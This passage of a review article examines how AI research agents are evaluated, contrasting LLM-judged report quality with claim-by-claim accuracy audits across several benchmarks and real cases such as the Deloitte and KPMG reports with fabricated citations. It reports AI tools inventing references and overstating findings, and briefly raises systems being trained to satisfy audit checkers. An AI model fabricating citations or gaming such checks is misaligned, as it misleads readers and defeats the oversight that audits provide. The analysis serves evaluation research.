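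Rasheed and colleagues haven't tested the design they argue for, but they answer several objections to it. They argue that provenance graphs would still be necessary with better models, because readers need to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is correct. They also argue that ordinary activity logs aren't enough, because logs record what an agent did but not why it thought the evidence supported its conclusion. In response to concerns about delay, they say that a short check during writing can prevent a much longer search for errors later.

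*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that such a design can work. The paper's system, XCIENTIST, plans and runs experiments while keeping links between sources, code, results and claims. Wang and colleagues audited its claims and those of three other systems on three research tasks. When their published counts are pooled, auditors could not verify the claim in 26 of 362 checks for XCIENTIST (7 percent), compared with 172 of 344 for the other systems (50 percent). Confirmed mismatches were rare for all of the systems, with 3 for XCIENTIST and 14 for the others combined. Better records mostly made claims easier to check, and there is less evidence that they made claims more accurate. Wang and colleagues were evaluating their own system, and they studied automated experiments, so the benefit could differ for reports based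 on web sources.

Records designed for auditors can also mislead them. Qian and Ge point out that the system under review produces these records, so developers may end up training it to satisfy the checker. They count establishing whether a check is reliable as part of the work of verification, along with preparing the records and running the checks.

### The audit as a floor

One objection to audits is that a report can pass every check and still be useless. A report on whether a town should build a bypass, for example, could consist of forty true, well-cited sentences about the history of road-building. People who favour audits generally concede this. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues state that DeepTRACE doesn't assess whether an answer is right. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the visible claims in its system's articles could be traced to their evidence, but stresses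 that this measures traceability, not factual correctness. Singha Roy and colleagues add that a claim can leave out important qualifications even when every source it cites supports it.

On this view, failing the audit is a reason not to rely on a report, but a report that passes isn't necessarily good.

There is still a case for checking every claim before judging a report's overall quality. A reader can see that a report is badly organised, and can ask for a shorter version or start with the section they need. But a wrong figure looks just like a right one, and finding it means checking the figures one by one. This argument is much weaker for omissions than for poor structure, because a reader new to the subject can't see what is missing. Requiring a report to disclose contradictory evidence helps only when that evidence is in a source the agent found.

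Supporters of audits also have to decide what minimum standard a report must meet. If every citation had to support its claim, none of the systems that Onweller and colleagues tested could pass reliably. A workable standard has to distinguish minor slips from material errors, which would change a conclusion or a decision based on it. Deloitte's defence of its report was, in effect, that its errors weren't material. To judge whether an error is material, someone has to work out what the conclusions depend on, and the share of claims that pass doesn't show this.

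## The case for keeping two separate scores

A third group of researchers would keep the overall rating and the claim audit separate because they measure different things. The two scores also matter for different decisions, since a few unreliable figures do less harm in an introduction to a field than in a budget. Combining the scores hides the difference, because a system with excellent analysis and poor factual accuracy can get the same result as one that is average at both.

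Several benchmarks score quality and factual support separately. In *DRBench* (2025), which tests research for companies, an LLM judge rates six qualities, such as depth and coherence, and a separate check tests whether the cited documents support the claims. Wu and colleagues don't show the quality judge the list of extracted claims, although it can request one narrow factual check per criterion if the answer could change the grade.

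*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* argues instead that a good report must be grounded in its sources, consistent across them and complete at the same time. Two scores can test for this if readers look at both, but a developer can advertise only the better one.

If the two scores measure different things, systems should rank differently on them. Different rankings don't prove that they do, since two noisy measurements of the same thing also disagree. Four benchmarks give both scores to the same systems. Their overall scores all come from LLM judges, so the comparison also depends on how well each judge agrees with people.

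### DeepResearch Bench

Du and colleagues' quality score, RACE, compares each report with a reference report. For each of 100 tasks, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigns weights to comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability, which are averaged over several attempts. It then writes criteria for that task. For a report on how remote work affects commercial property, one criterion might be whether the report covers differences between cities. Before the scoring, a model removes the citations and reference lists, because complicated citation formats can interfere with the judging. RACE therefore can't take the quality of a report's sources into account.

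Du and colleagues' citation score, FACT, uses a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check whether the cited pages support the statements. It doesn't check uncited claims. Citation accuracy is averaged over tasks, and a report with no citations counts as zero. FACT also counts "effective citations", the average number of supported statements per report.

Du and colleagues tested four research agents and 12 language models that had ordinary web search. Among the agents, Gemini scored highest on quality and Perplexity on citation accuracy. Among the language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both had a citation accuracy of about 94 percent, but their quality scores were 28 and 41.

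In the published averages for all 16 systems, quality has a Pearson correlation of about −0.26 with citation accuracy. (Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) Its correlation with the number of effective citations is 0.67, or 0.53 without Gemini, which had 111 effective citations per report. The judge thus tended to give higher quality scores to systems whose reports had more supported material, but not to systems with a larger share of citations that held up. That makes sense for a judge that rewards coverage and can't see the citations.

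To validate RACE, Du and colleagues had three experts grade the four agents' reports on each of the 50 Chinese tasks. The judge agreed with the experts' average about which of two reports was better in 71 percent of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other in 68 percent. An average of three opinions is a steadier target than one, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert. They did not run this test on the English tasks. Gemini also both judged the reports and wrote the reference reports, which could favour its own style. But the experts' average grades for the four agents closely tracked the judge's, so this bias probably explains little of the gap between the agents. For FACT, the model's verdicts on 100 statements matched 96 percent of the human "support" verdicts and 92 percent of the "not support" verdicts.

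### FINDER

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had experts rewrite the same 100 tasks to be longer and more specific, then applied RACE and FACT to a new set of systems. They call the new benchmark FINDER. Gemini again led on quality, with 50.95. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research came third on quality but led on citation accuracy, with 66 percent to Gemini's 57.

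Perplexity's citation accuracy fell from 90 percent to 5 percent. This drop looks more like a technical failure than a result of the harder prompts, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as the reason for the lower scores. Perplexity still averaged 29 effective citations per report. If both figures were right, each report would contain about 560 cited statements (29.31 ÷ 0.0525), compared with about 35 on the original benchmark.

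According to an appendix, FACT returned no valid results for some systems because publishers' websites blocked the page reader, some web addresses didn't exist, the software mistook ordinary references for addresses, and some requests timed out. The same problems could have lowered the scores of systems that did get results. The evaluation in *Thomson* (2026), which also scores completeness and factuality separately, leaves out any source it can't retrieve. Reports therefore aren't penalized for blocked pages, but they may also escape a penalty for made-up addresses.

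FINDER therefore confirms that the system with the best quality score need not have the best citation score, but its citation scores are poor evidence of how far apart the systems are. Its quality scores also lack their own human check, because Zhang and colleagues compared a model with experts on checklists and types of failure but not on RACE.

### DeepResearchEval

*DeepResearchEval* collected 100 reports from each of nine products, nearly all in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded their quality out of 10. Its instructions ruled out extra criteria on factual accuracy because a separate system handled that. In that system, GPT-5 mini searched the web to check each report's factual statements, with or without citations. The factual ratio is the share of checked statements that were right.

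The last column below is a recalculation from the published counts, because the factual ratio treats unverifiable claims as failures.

| System | Quality | Statements per report | Factual ratio | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.51 | 87.0 | 76.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.53 | 57.3 | 60.7% | 10.8% |
| OpenAI | 7.28 | 46.0 | 76.2% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 | 7.17 | 37.5 | 72.4% | 9.0% |
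| Doubao | 7.06 | 80.8 | 69.5% | 9.2% |
| Grok 4 | 6.92 | 47.2 | 61.8% | 11.5% |
| Perplexity | 6.86 | 61.3 | 58.9% | 14.8% |
| Manus | 5.95 | 57.9 | 82.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek | 5.25 | 25.1 | 76.4% | 7.2% |

Gemini ranked first on quality and second on factual ratio. Manus had the highest factual ratio but the second-lowest quality score. Claude ranked second on quality, but only Perplexity had a lower factual ratio.

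Ranking the systems by their share of wrong claims changes the order only slightly, moving OpenAI ahead of DeepSeek and Claude ahead of Grok. The recalculation matters more for interpreting the scores. The checker found 11 percent of Claude's claims wrong and couldn't settle another 29 percent, so Claude's factual ratio of 61 percent doesn't mean that the remaining 39 percent were false.

DeepSeek's factual ratio almost equaled Gemini's, but its reports made far fewer statements. The average Gemini report had 67 right statements and 4 wrong ones, while the average DeepSeek report had 19 right and 2 wrong. The share of wrong statements matters to someone who takes one figure from a report, but someone who relies on the whole report may care more about the number of errors, which was lower for DeepSeek.

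Across the nine systems, the correlation between quality and factual ratio is about −0.24. Without Gemini it is −0.55. The correlation between quality and the share of wrong claims is 0.04, which is practically zero. Nine systems are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely. If they were a random sample of research agents, a 95 percent confidence interval around −0.24 would run from about −0.78 to 0.51.

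The design also partly explains the weak link. When a judge is told to ignore accuracy, we can't tell from its scores whether people's overall ratings depend on accuracy. A person who spots a false claim may well mark down the whole report.

The team also did not compare the quality scores with human ratings. They tried GPT-5 as a second judge, and it gave much lower scores but ranked seven of the nine systems in the same position. Two models can agree because they share preferences. *ReportLogic* (2026), a benchmark for the logic of research reports, concludes that off-the-shelf LLM judges remain vulnerable to superficial cues. The team did compare the fact-checker with four human experts, and it agreed with them on 73 percent of 80 statements.

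Perplexity had the most accurate citations of the four agents in DeepResearch Bench but the lowest factual ratio here. This may be because the first audit checked whether claims were supported by their sources, while the second checked whether they were true. A system that accurately repeats mistaken sources would pass only the first. False uncited claims could also lower the factual ratio without affecting citation accuracy, because only the second audit checks them.

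The benchmarks also used different tasks, and Du and colleagues collected their Perplexity reports in April 2025, four months before the DeepResearchEval team. In August 2025, Perplexity scored only 58 percent for citation accuracy on DeepTRACE, which checks whether sources support the claims, not whether the claims are true. So by then Perplexity could score low even on an audit of support. Changes in the product, the tasks or the checking method may explain more of the difference between the scores than unreliable sources do. Running both audits on the same reports would show whether that is right.

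### MiroEval

In *MiroEval*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 systems on 70 text-only questions, using reports from March 2026. GPT-5.1 graded quality and GPT-5 mini checked the facts. The fact-checking method was adapted from DeepResearchEval, and the two teams share several members, so the test isn't fully independent of DeepResearchEval. Ye and colleagues work with MiroMind, which developed three of the 13 systems, including the top scorer.

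The table shows five of the systems. "Insight" is one part of the quality score, and the claim counts are totals over the 70 reports.

| System | Quality | Insight | Right | Wrong | Unverifiable | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 76.7 | 80.3 | 3,746 | 161 | 673 | 81.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.7 | 79.8 | 3,702 | 595 | 1,256 | 65.4 |
| OpenAI | 73.8 | 74.3 | 3,335 | 170 | 496 | 83.3 |
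| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 | 76.6 | 4,039 | 526 | 1,068 | 71.3 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 55.4 | 54.8 | 1,972 | 191 | 459 | 72.6 |

Kimi had the highest quality score outside MiroMind, but its factuality score was almost 18 points below OpenAI's. Manus had the lowest quality score of all 13 systems but was slightly more factual than Gemini. Ye and colleagues also average the two scores, which gives Kimi 70.6 and Gemini 71.3. A buyer who saw only the average would think the two were much alike, although Kimi scored higher on quality and Gemini scored higher on factuality.

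The parts of the quality score help explain how this can happen. Insight scores varied most between systems, with a range of about 25 points. Specificity, which covers detailed and well-grounded content, was the lowest-scoring part for nearly every system. Kimi had the best specificity score of all 13 systems but one of the worst records on facts. The judge apparently rewarded precise detail without establishing whether it was right.

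Ye and colleagues describe the link between quality and factuality as a weak positive correlation. The correlation in their published scores is 0.51, but it drops to 0.23 without MiroMind's own three systems and to −0.25 without OpenAI as well. Whether it is positive or negative therefore depends on a few systems that do well on both measures.

Ye and colleagues also report a "precision–volume trade-off", in which systems that make more claims tend to get a smaller share of them right, though the correlation is only about −0.22. Gemini and ChatGLM fit the pattern, with over 4,000 correct claims each but more than 500 wrong ones. Grok doesn't, since it made relatively few claims and had the lowest factuality. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off isn't inevitable, because MiroThinker-H1 made more claims than OpenAI with fewer errors.

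They attribute the mismatch between the two scores to differences in how systems balance ambitious analysis against fact-checking. They think Kimi offers interesting interpretations without enough evidence, while Manus is careful but shallow. Manus made few errors partly because it made fewer claims, though its share of wrong claims, 7 percent, was also lower than every other system's except OpenAI's and MiroMind's.

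The explanation is less convincing for Kimi. The fact-checker checks things like quantities, dates and events, so many of Kimi's 595 wrong claims were probably ordinary factual errors, not bold interpretations. MiroThinker-H1 also scored slightly higher than Kimi on insight with about a quarter as many wrong claims, which suggests that ambition doesn't have to produce errors, even if it makes checking harder.

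The two scores responded differently when the tasks changed, which is better evidence that they measure different things. Ten of the systems also answered 30 questions that came with images or other files. Their average quality was 5.4 points lower than on the text-only questions, while their average factuality was only 0.2 points lower. Qwen lost 15 points on quality and 3 on factuality. Some systems' factuality changed much more than the average, with Grok's rising by almost 8 points and OpenAI's falling by about 6.

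Some evidence also counts against keeping the scores separate. Ye and colleagues scored each system's research process, including how deeply it investigated and whether its report matched its findings. This process score correlated at 0.88 with the average of the quality and factuality scores. Good research seems to improve both, so the two scores can share a cause even when they rank systems differently.

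To validate MiroEval's ranking of ten systems, five volunteers ranked the same systems on five questions, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.95. The volunteers saw the research process as well as the reports, and MiroEval's ranking combined quality, factuality and process. The correlation therefore supports the combined score, but the quality score was not tested separately against human judgment.

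### Correlations across systems and across reports

None of these correlations tells a reader whether a well-written report is likely to be accurate. They compare averages for whole systems, and the relationship between individual reports can run the other way. Suppose three systems write two reports each:

| System | First report: quality, factuality | Second report: quality, factuality | Average: quality, factuality |
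|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 80% | 6, 60% | 5, 70% |
| B | 5, 85% | 7, 65% | 6, 75% |
| C | 6, 90% | 8, 70% | 7, 80% |

Across the three systems' average scores, the correlation between quality and factuality is 1. But each system's higher-rated report is its less accurate one, and the correlation across all six reports is −0.48. A buyer choosing a system could rely on the correlation between averages, but it would mislead someone judging a single report.

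Tests of LLM judges against human experts show a similar gap. Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.995 between the judge's average scores for the four agents and the experts' averages. Across the four reports on each task, the correlation averaged only 0.60, even after they dropped the 13 tasks on which the experts disagreed most. A much simpler judge, which scored reports without the special criteria or the reference report, reached 0.989 across agents but only 0.40 within tasks. Almost any reasonable judge can rank four systems after 50 tasks, but judging a single report is much harder.

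The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday research tasks, describes a study of 210 reports as a test of agreement "at the report level", but its correlation of 0.89 between people and an automatic score comes from ranking seven systems.

To find out whether quality predicts accuracy, researchers need both scores for every report. They could then correlate the scores among reports on the same question, so that easy questions, which can raise both scores, don't inflate the correlation, and average the results over many questions. They could also compare each system's own reports with one another. DeepResearchEval scored 900 reports both ways, so these comparisons would require no new data. *DRBench Pro* (2026) uses a suitable design to test automatic scores against human ratings. Three annotators rated 72 reports from six agents on 12 cases,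 and the team calculated correlations within each case before averaging them. Auditing the claims in those 72 reports would let researchers compare quality with accuracy using human ratings instead of an LLM judge's.

Such a study would also have to measure how noisy each score is, because noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is. A standard approximation is

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

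Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't noise. If the true correlation between the two scores is 0.8 and their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.52. Researchers could wrongly conclude that the scores measure largely different things. Scoring some reports twice would let them correct for the noise.

*ASTRA* (2026) provides data closer to what is needed, though from a different setting. ASTRA is an AI system that investigates technical support tickets and writes reports on them. Across 987 cases, accuracy correlated at 0.32 with completeness, 0.28 with relevance, 0.22 with clarity and 0.15 with technical depth. The longest fifth of the reports were slightly less accurate than the shortest fifth. The team concludes that the scores measure largely independent qualities.

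That conclusion may be too strong. The presentation scores were nearly all close to the maximum, and a score that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. Each report also received a single accuracy grade, not a claim-by-claim audit. Still, the correlations are all positive, so a clear and complete report was somewhat more likely to be accurate. But completeness, which has the strongest correlation, accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in accuracy, far too little to replace checking the facts.

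## Reports rated highly that failed a claim audit

Because quality and accuracy are weakly linked, a report can be rated highly and still fail a claim audit. Showing that a particular report did so requires both a rating and an audit of the same text, and few of the best-known cases have both.

| Case | Who rated or approved it | Who audited it | Same text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four search engines, 2023 | 34 crowd workers | the same workers | yes |
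| Kosmos, 2025 | research groups working with its developers | scientists whom the developers asked | unclear |
| Deloitte report, 2025 | the government department that paid for it | one university researcher | yes |
| KPMG report, 2025 | KPMG, which published it | a company that sells AI detection tools | yes |
| NeurIPS papers | at least three reviewers per paper | the same company | probably, unless authors changed references after review |

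### Four search engines in 2023

The oldest case is the audit in which Liu and colleagues introduced citation precision and recall. In early 2023, they put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries included Google searches, Reddit questions and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. The answers were much shorter than a research agent's report, and the products have changed so much that the scores are now of historical interest.

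Each crowd worker first rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that an answer was helpful and informative, and then checked that answer's citations. The two steps together took about four minutes for an answer with citations.

The average rating was 4.50 out of 5, but citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of sentences, and only 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

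| Search engine | Perceived utility (out of 5) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

YouChat had the highest rating, although its citations fully supported only about one in nine sentences. Some of its uncited sentences were probably true, so its users may have been better informed than one would infer from that fraction.

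Perceived utility and citation precision had a correlation of −0.96, but across only four search engines. If these were a random sample of search engines, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from almost −1 to about 0. With so few engines, a single one can reverse a correlation. Utility and citation recall have a correlation of −0.53 across all four engines, but +0.96 without YouChat. The utility ratings also differ by only 0.28 points from lowest to highest.

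Liu and colleagues write that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. A correlation between systems' averages can't show that this holds for individual answers, but they released their annotations, so other researchers could test it.

They attribute this to some engines copying more than others. A page nearly always supports text copied from it, but that text may not answer the question. For example, when they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat accurately cited pages for statements it had copied about biological evolution, which didn't answer the question. An engine that copies less can write a more relevant answer, but it is also more likely to write something its sources don't contain.

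Citation precision had a correlation of 0.80 with the similarity between the engines' sentences and their sources, which fits this account. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because YouChat's citations were less accurate than Perplexity's even though its wording was closer to its sources.

### Kosmos

Kosmos, an "AI scientist" from Edison Scientific, produces output much closer to a modern research report. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective. It then spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses, and writes a report on what it found. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Every statement in the reports cites either code or a paper.

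In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked collaborating research groups how long their labs would have taken to produce the same findings without AI tools. The seven estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. The groups also picked out the findings they considered valuable, and generally rated them as moderately to completely novel and as the product of moderate to deep reasoning.

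These raters had a stake in the project. Some of the groups had supplied the datasets, and the paper credits ten of its authors, including one at Edison, with evaluating Kosmos's output. The paper doesn't specify whether they estimated the time saved, checked accuracy or did both.

An estimate in months also measures effort. Mitchener and colleagues made a second estimate of 4.1 months by allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. That figure would be the same if every result were false, because a wrong analysis is allowed the same two hours as a right one.

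For the accuracy check, they took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge each one. The paper gives only percentages for the three types of statement, but these whole numbers fit them exactly:

| Type of statement | Accurate statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

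The scientists had to analyse the dataset themselves or search the literature, without using the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The audit therefore tested whether statements were true, not whether Kosmos's citations supported them. The rules were fairly generous, since an analysis didn't have to reproduce the exact numbers and a statement about the literature could pass even if the evidence for parts of it was inconclusive. When a scientist was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict.

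A typical Kosmos report contains three or four accounts of discoveries with about 25 claims each. At the same error rate, 15 to 20 of its claims would be wrong.

The test for synthesis statements was easier in one respect, because the scientists assumed that the results Kosmos reported were correct and judged only whether its conclusion followed from them. In one case, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0 percent of one class of membrane fats in mice whose brains had cooled and 30.0 percent in mice kept warm. Kosmos concluded that the brain was remodelling its membranes in a way that could help protect them in the cold. The evaluator rejected this conclusion because the untreated mice were in between, at 30.6 percent, and nothing showed that such a small change would affect the membranes.

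The 57.9 percent therefore leaves out the risk that the results themselves are wrong. Suppose a conclusion rests on two data statements, each with an independent 85.5 percent chance of being accurate. The chance that both are accurate and the conclusion follows from them is 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.579, or about 42 percent. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate of sound inferences could plausibly be from 36 to 77 percent. Still, the gap between synthesis and the other two types is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

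Synthesis is also probably what readers of such a report want most. A lab that already has the data can run a correlation itself, but it turns to Kosmos to explain what the correlations mean and suggest what to test next. The questionnaire for the research groups likewise reserved its top depth grade for findings that required "synthesis across multiple ideas". A finding could therefore earn the top grade for the kind of reasoning that failed the audit in 8 of 19 cases.

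Mitchener and colleagues think synthesis was weakest because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also noted that it makes claims that are too strong. Overstating a finding could lower a report's audit score and still raise its rating, because an overstated finding looks more novel than a cautious one.

A good story also seems to have influenced how the team presented one of the paper's seven showcased discoveries, on Alzheimer's disease. Kosmos wrote a report after 8 cycles of work and another after 35. The team found the earlier one more cohesive, wrote new titles and summaries based on it, and had Kosmos produce a final report from those summaries and the full set of analyses. They did then check the discovery by rerunning the analysis and by using data from another study.

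The research groups may still have been right to value Kosmos highly. The paper doesn't match the time estimates with the audit results for individual reports, so it is unclear whether the findings the groups valued most were among the ones that failed. Mitchener and colleagues argue that Kosmos is valuable because its broad exploration turns up true and interesting results, even though it isn't always right. A lab that treats the report as a list of leads could save months of work even if a fifth of the statements are wrong. But Mitchener and colleagues also acknowledge that experts need a lot of time to find the valuable discoveries, and the estimate of 6.14 months saved doesn't subtract that time.

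### Three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), two researchers outside the project, separately tested three hypotheses about radiation that Kosmos had generated. They checked whether randomly chosen genes would have done just as well. Nobody rated these reports, so the study only adds to the evidence on accuracy.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps control the response to DNA damage. Across four cell lines the correlation was −0.40, opposite to the prediction, and 76 percent of random five-gene sets produced a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, but "unsupported" would be fairer, because four cell lines are hardly enough to settle it. Even if the two rankings had matched perfectly, a conventional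 test would give a 1 in 12 chance of a correlation that strong, in either direction, arising by chance alone.

Kosmos also proposed that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, predicts how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. In 16 cell lines, OGT had a correlation of 0.23 with that response, and about a third of random genes had a correlation at least as high. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39 percent of random genes reached.

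Nusrat and Nusrat consider CDO1 a well-supported discovery, but they tested it on the same data from which Kosmos had derived the idea. New data would be a much better test. If a dataset covers 20,000 genes, 0.39 percent of them is 78 genes, so a system that searches the whole set will find some strong correlations whether or not they mean anything. But Kosmos also drew on the literature when it chose CDO1, which makes a pure fluke less likely.

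The third hypothesis was that the activity of 12 genes could predict which prostate cancer patients would relapse after treatment. Among 248 patients, the 12-gene score ranked patients by risk slightly better than guessing, with a concordance index of 0.613, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fewer than 2 percent of random 12-gene sets did as well. But 37 percent of random sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients at least as sharply. Nusrat and Nusrat call the result plausible but uncertain.

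Their results are broadly consistent with the 57.9 percent for synthesis, although three hypotheses are far too few to estimate a rate. They also warn that Kosmos's articulate explanations can hide how weak the evidence is. The p53 hypothesis, for instance, makes good biological sense, which might make it more convincing to a reader who knew the field.

### Reports from consulting firms

Outside research, published reports seldom come with a rating. The nearest equivalent is that an institution accepted or published them. This is a rough substitute, because a client may accept a report for covering what the contract asked for, and a firm that publishes its own report is judging its own work.

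Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) agreed to pay 440,000 Australian dollars for a Deloitte report and put it on its website in July 2025, according to Newsday (2025). Chris Rudge, an outside academic, read the same version and found errors in it. Correspondence that DEWR later released includes a journalist's enquiry on behalf of a welfare academic. The enquiry lists a book attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, with a publisher, a year and page numbers, so the reference looked like any other.

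The revised report disclosed that Deloitte had used an AI system, Azure OpenAI, to help create it (Fortune, 2025). Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department in a letter on 14 October. The reader who found the errors reported those he happened to notice and didn't audit the report systematically, so his findings establish that it contained fabrications but not what share of its claims were wrong.

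The KPMG report from October 2025 had a more thorough check. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined all 45 citations, which accompany case studies of companies using AI agents. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false citations, asked whether each reference was accurate. For the 33 it could trace to a likely source, it also asked whether that source supported the case study. Combining its two sets of verdicts gives these counts:

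| GPTZero's verdict on the reference | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Hallucinated | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Too vague to trace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 45 citations (27 percent) led to a source that fully supported the claim. Of the 33 citations that GPTZero could trace, 36 percent did.

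The table also shows why checking references can't replace checking claims. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim. GPTZero called 16 references hallucinated, usually because they had a garbled title or the wrong author, but 6 of them fully supported their claims. One case study described AI agents at KPN, a Dutch telecoms company, but the agents in the source were human. The article cited for the claim about the bank UBS was correctly titled but doesn't describe AI agents.

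GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and some of its verdicts are debatable. It marked one citation down to partial support because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, but a poor source can still support a claim. It also had to guess which source a garbled reference was for.

The Financial Times checked the main findings with the organisations involved, in an article republished by Swissinfo as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect" and Swiss Federal Railways called those about its services "not accurate". Transport for London used the milder term "misleading". A spokesperson for NHS Greater Manchester said the claim about AI agents triaging patients didn't really align with the press release behind it, which was about a tool for diagnosing lung cancer.

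That is good evidence that important claims were wrong, but less is known about how the errors arose. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool was told to find companies using AI agents and added agents to stories that had none. KPMG said it was investigating but didn't confirm the cause.

KPMG withdrew the report after it had been public for about eight months. Trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had repeated its findings, which suggests that they thought it credible, though none of them graded it. EY had retracted a study over fake footnotes a month before KPMG's withdrawal, and TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research* describes AI hallucinations in PwC reports. All of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms have therefore had at least one such case.

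### Accepted papers with nonexistent references

Peer review comes closer to an overall rating, because reviewers assess each paper's merits to help decide whether to accept it. GPTZero also checked papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Fortune (2026) reported that it found hundreds of invented citations in at least 53 papers, even though at least three reviewers had assessed each one. Some references were to papers, authors or journals that don't exist. Others started from a real paper but changed the title, added or dropped authors, or turned an author's initials into a guessed first name.

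These papers failed a check of their references, which is narrower than an audit of their claims. People submitted them as their own research, presumably with some help from AI. An experiment can be sound even if the paper describing it cites a nonexistent study, so the reviewers' overall verdict could still be right in many cases. The 53 papers are also a small share of the thousands NeurIPS accepts each year.

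*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers for the same problem. The team searched academic databases for each cited title and counted those with no match. Typing errors and obscure sources had left some titles unmatched even before ChatGPT, so the team used the earlier rate as a baseline and attributed the increase to AI. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central, a collection of peer-reviewed papers, and 1.91 percent in SSRN, a collection of social science preprints. The team estimates that the four collections it studied gained almost 147,000 hallucinated citations in 2025.

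Most of the affected papers had only a few bad references. A paper with one invented reference out of fifty would score 98 percent on this check, so the problem would barely lower a simple average.

To see whether journals catch these errors, the team checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained. This is close to a test of the same text before and after peer review. The method can't prove that any particular reference is invented, because some unmatched references are ordinary mistakes.

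Overall judgements did filter out some hallucinated references. The team also examined almost 31,000 manuscripts that moderators at arXiv, a large preprint site, had rejected, and found hallucinated references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so manuscripts with invented references evidently tended to have other faults that moderators or their screening software could detect. But an estimated 78.8 percent of the nonexistent references were in manuscripts that the moderators accepted.

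## Reports with accurate claims that were judged poor or misleading

Some reports have the opposite problem. Their claims are mostly accurate, but readers learn little from them or come away with a false impression.

### The Spanish plume study

The Spanish plume is a weather pattern that meteorologists associate with severe thunderstorms in western Europe. In 2025 David Schultz of the University of Manchester and two colleagues published a review of 102 articles that use the term. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave the same articles to Claude Code, Codex and NotebookLM and asked each tool for a critical synthesis under ten headings. The tools had to use only these articles, give a source and page number for every claim, and say where the articles gave no evidence.

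Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, a storm researcher who had no part in the 2025 review, graded the results without knowing which tool had written each one. Both co-wrote the new study. They scored each of the ten sections from 1 to 5 on writing quality, depth, veracity, insight and usefulness, for a total of 300 ratings.

| Tool | Reviewer | Veracity | Insight | Usefulness | Average of all five criteria |
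|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Schultz | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.32 |
| Claude Code | Anderson-Frey | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.82 |
| NotebookLM | Schultz | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.68 |
| NotebookLM | Anderson-Frey | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.78 |
| Codex | Schultz | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.34 |
| Codex | Anderson-Frey | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.92 |

Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the syntheses were largely accurate but offered little insight. Both reviewers rated every tool higher on veracity than on insight, but the evidence that the syntheses offered little insight comes mostly from Anderson-Frey, who called the outputs "fine, but quite uninsightful". Schultz rated Claude's synthesis almost as highly for insight as for veracity, and higher still for usefulness.

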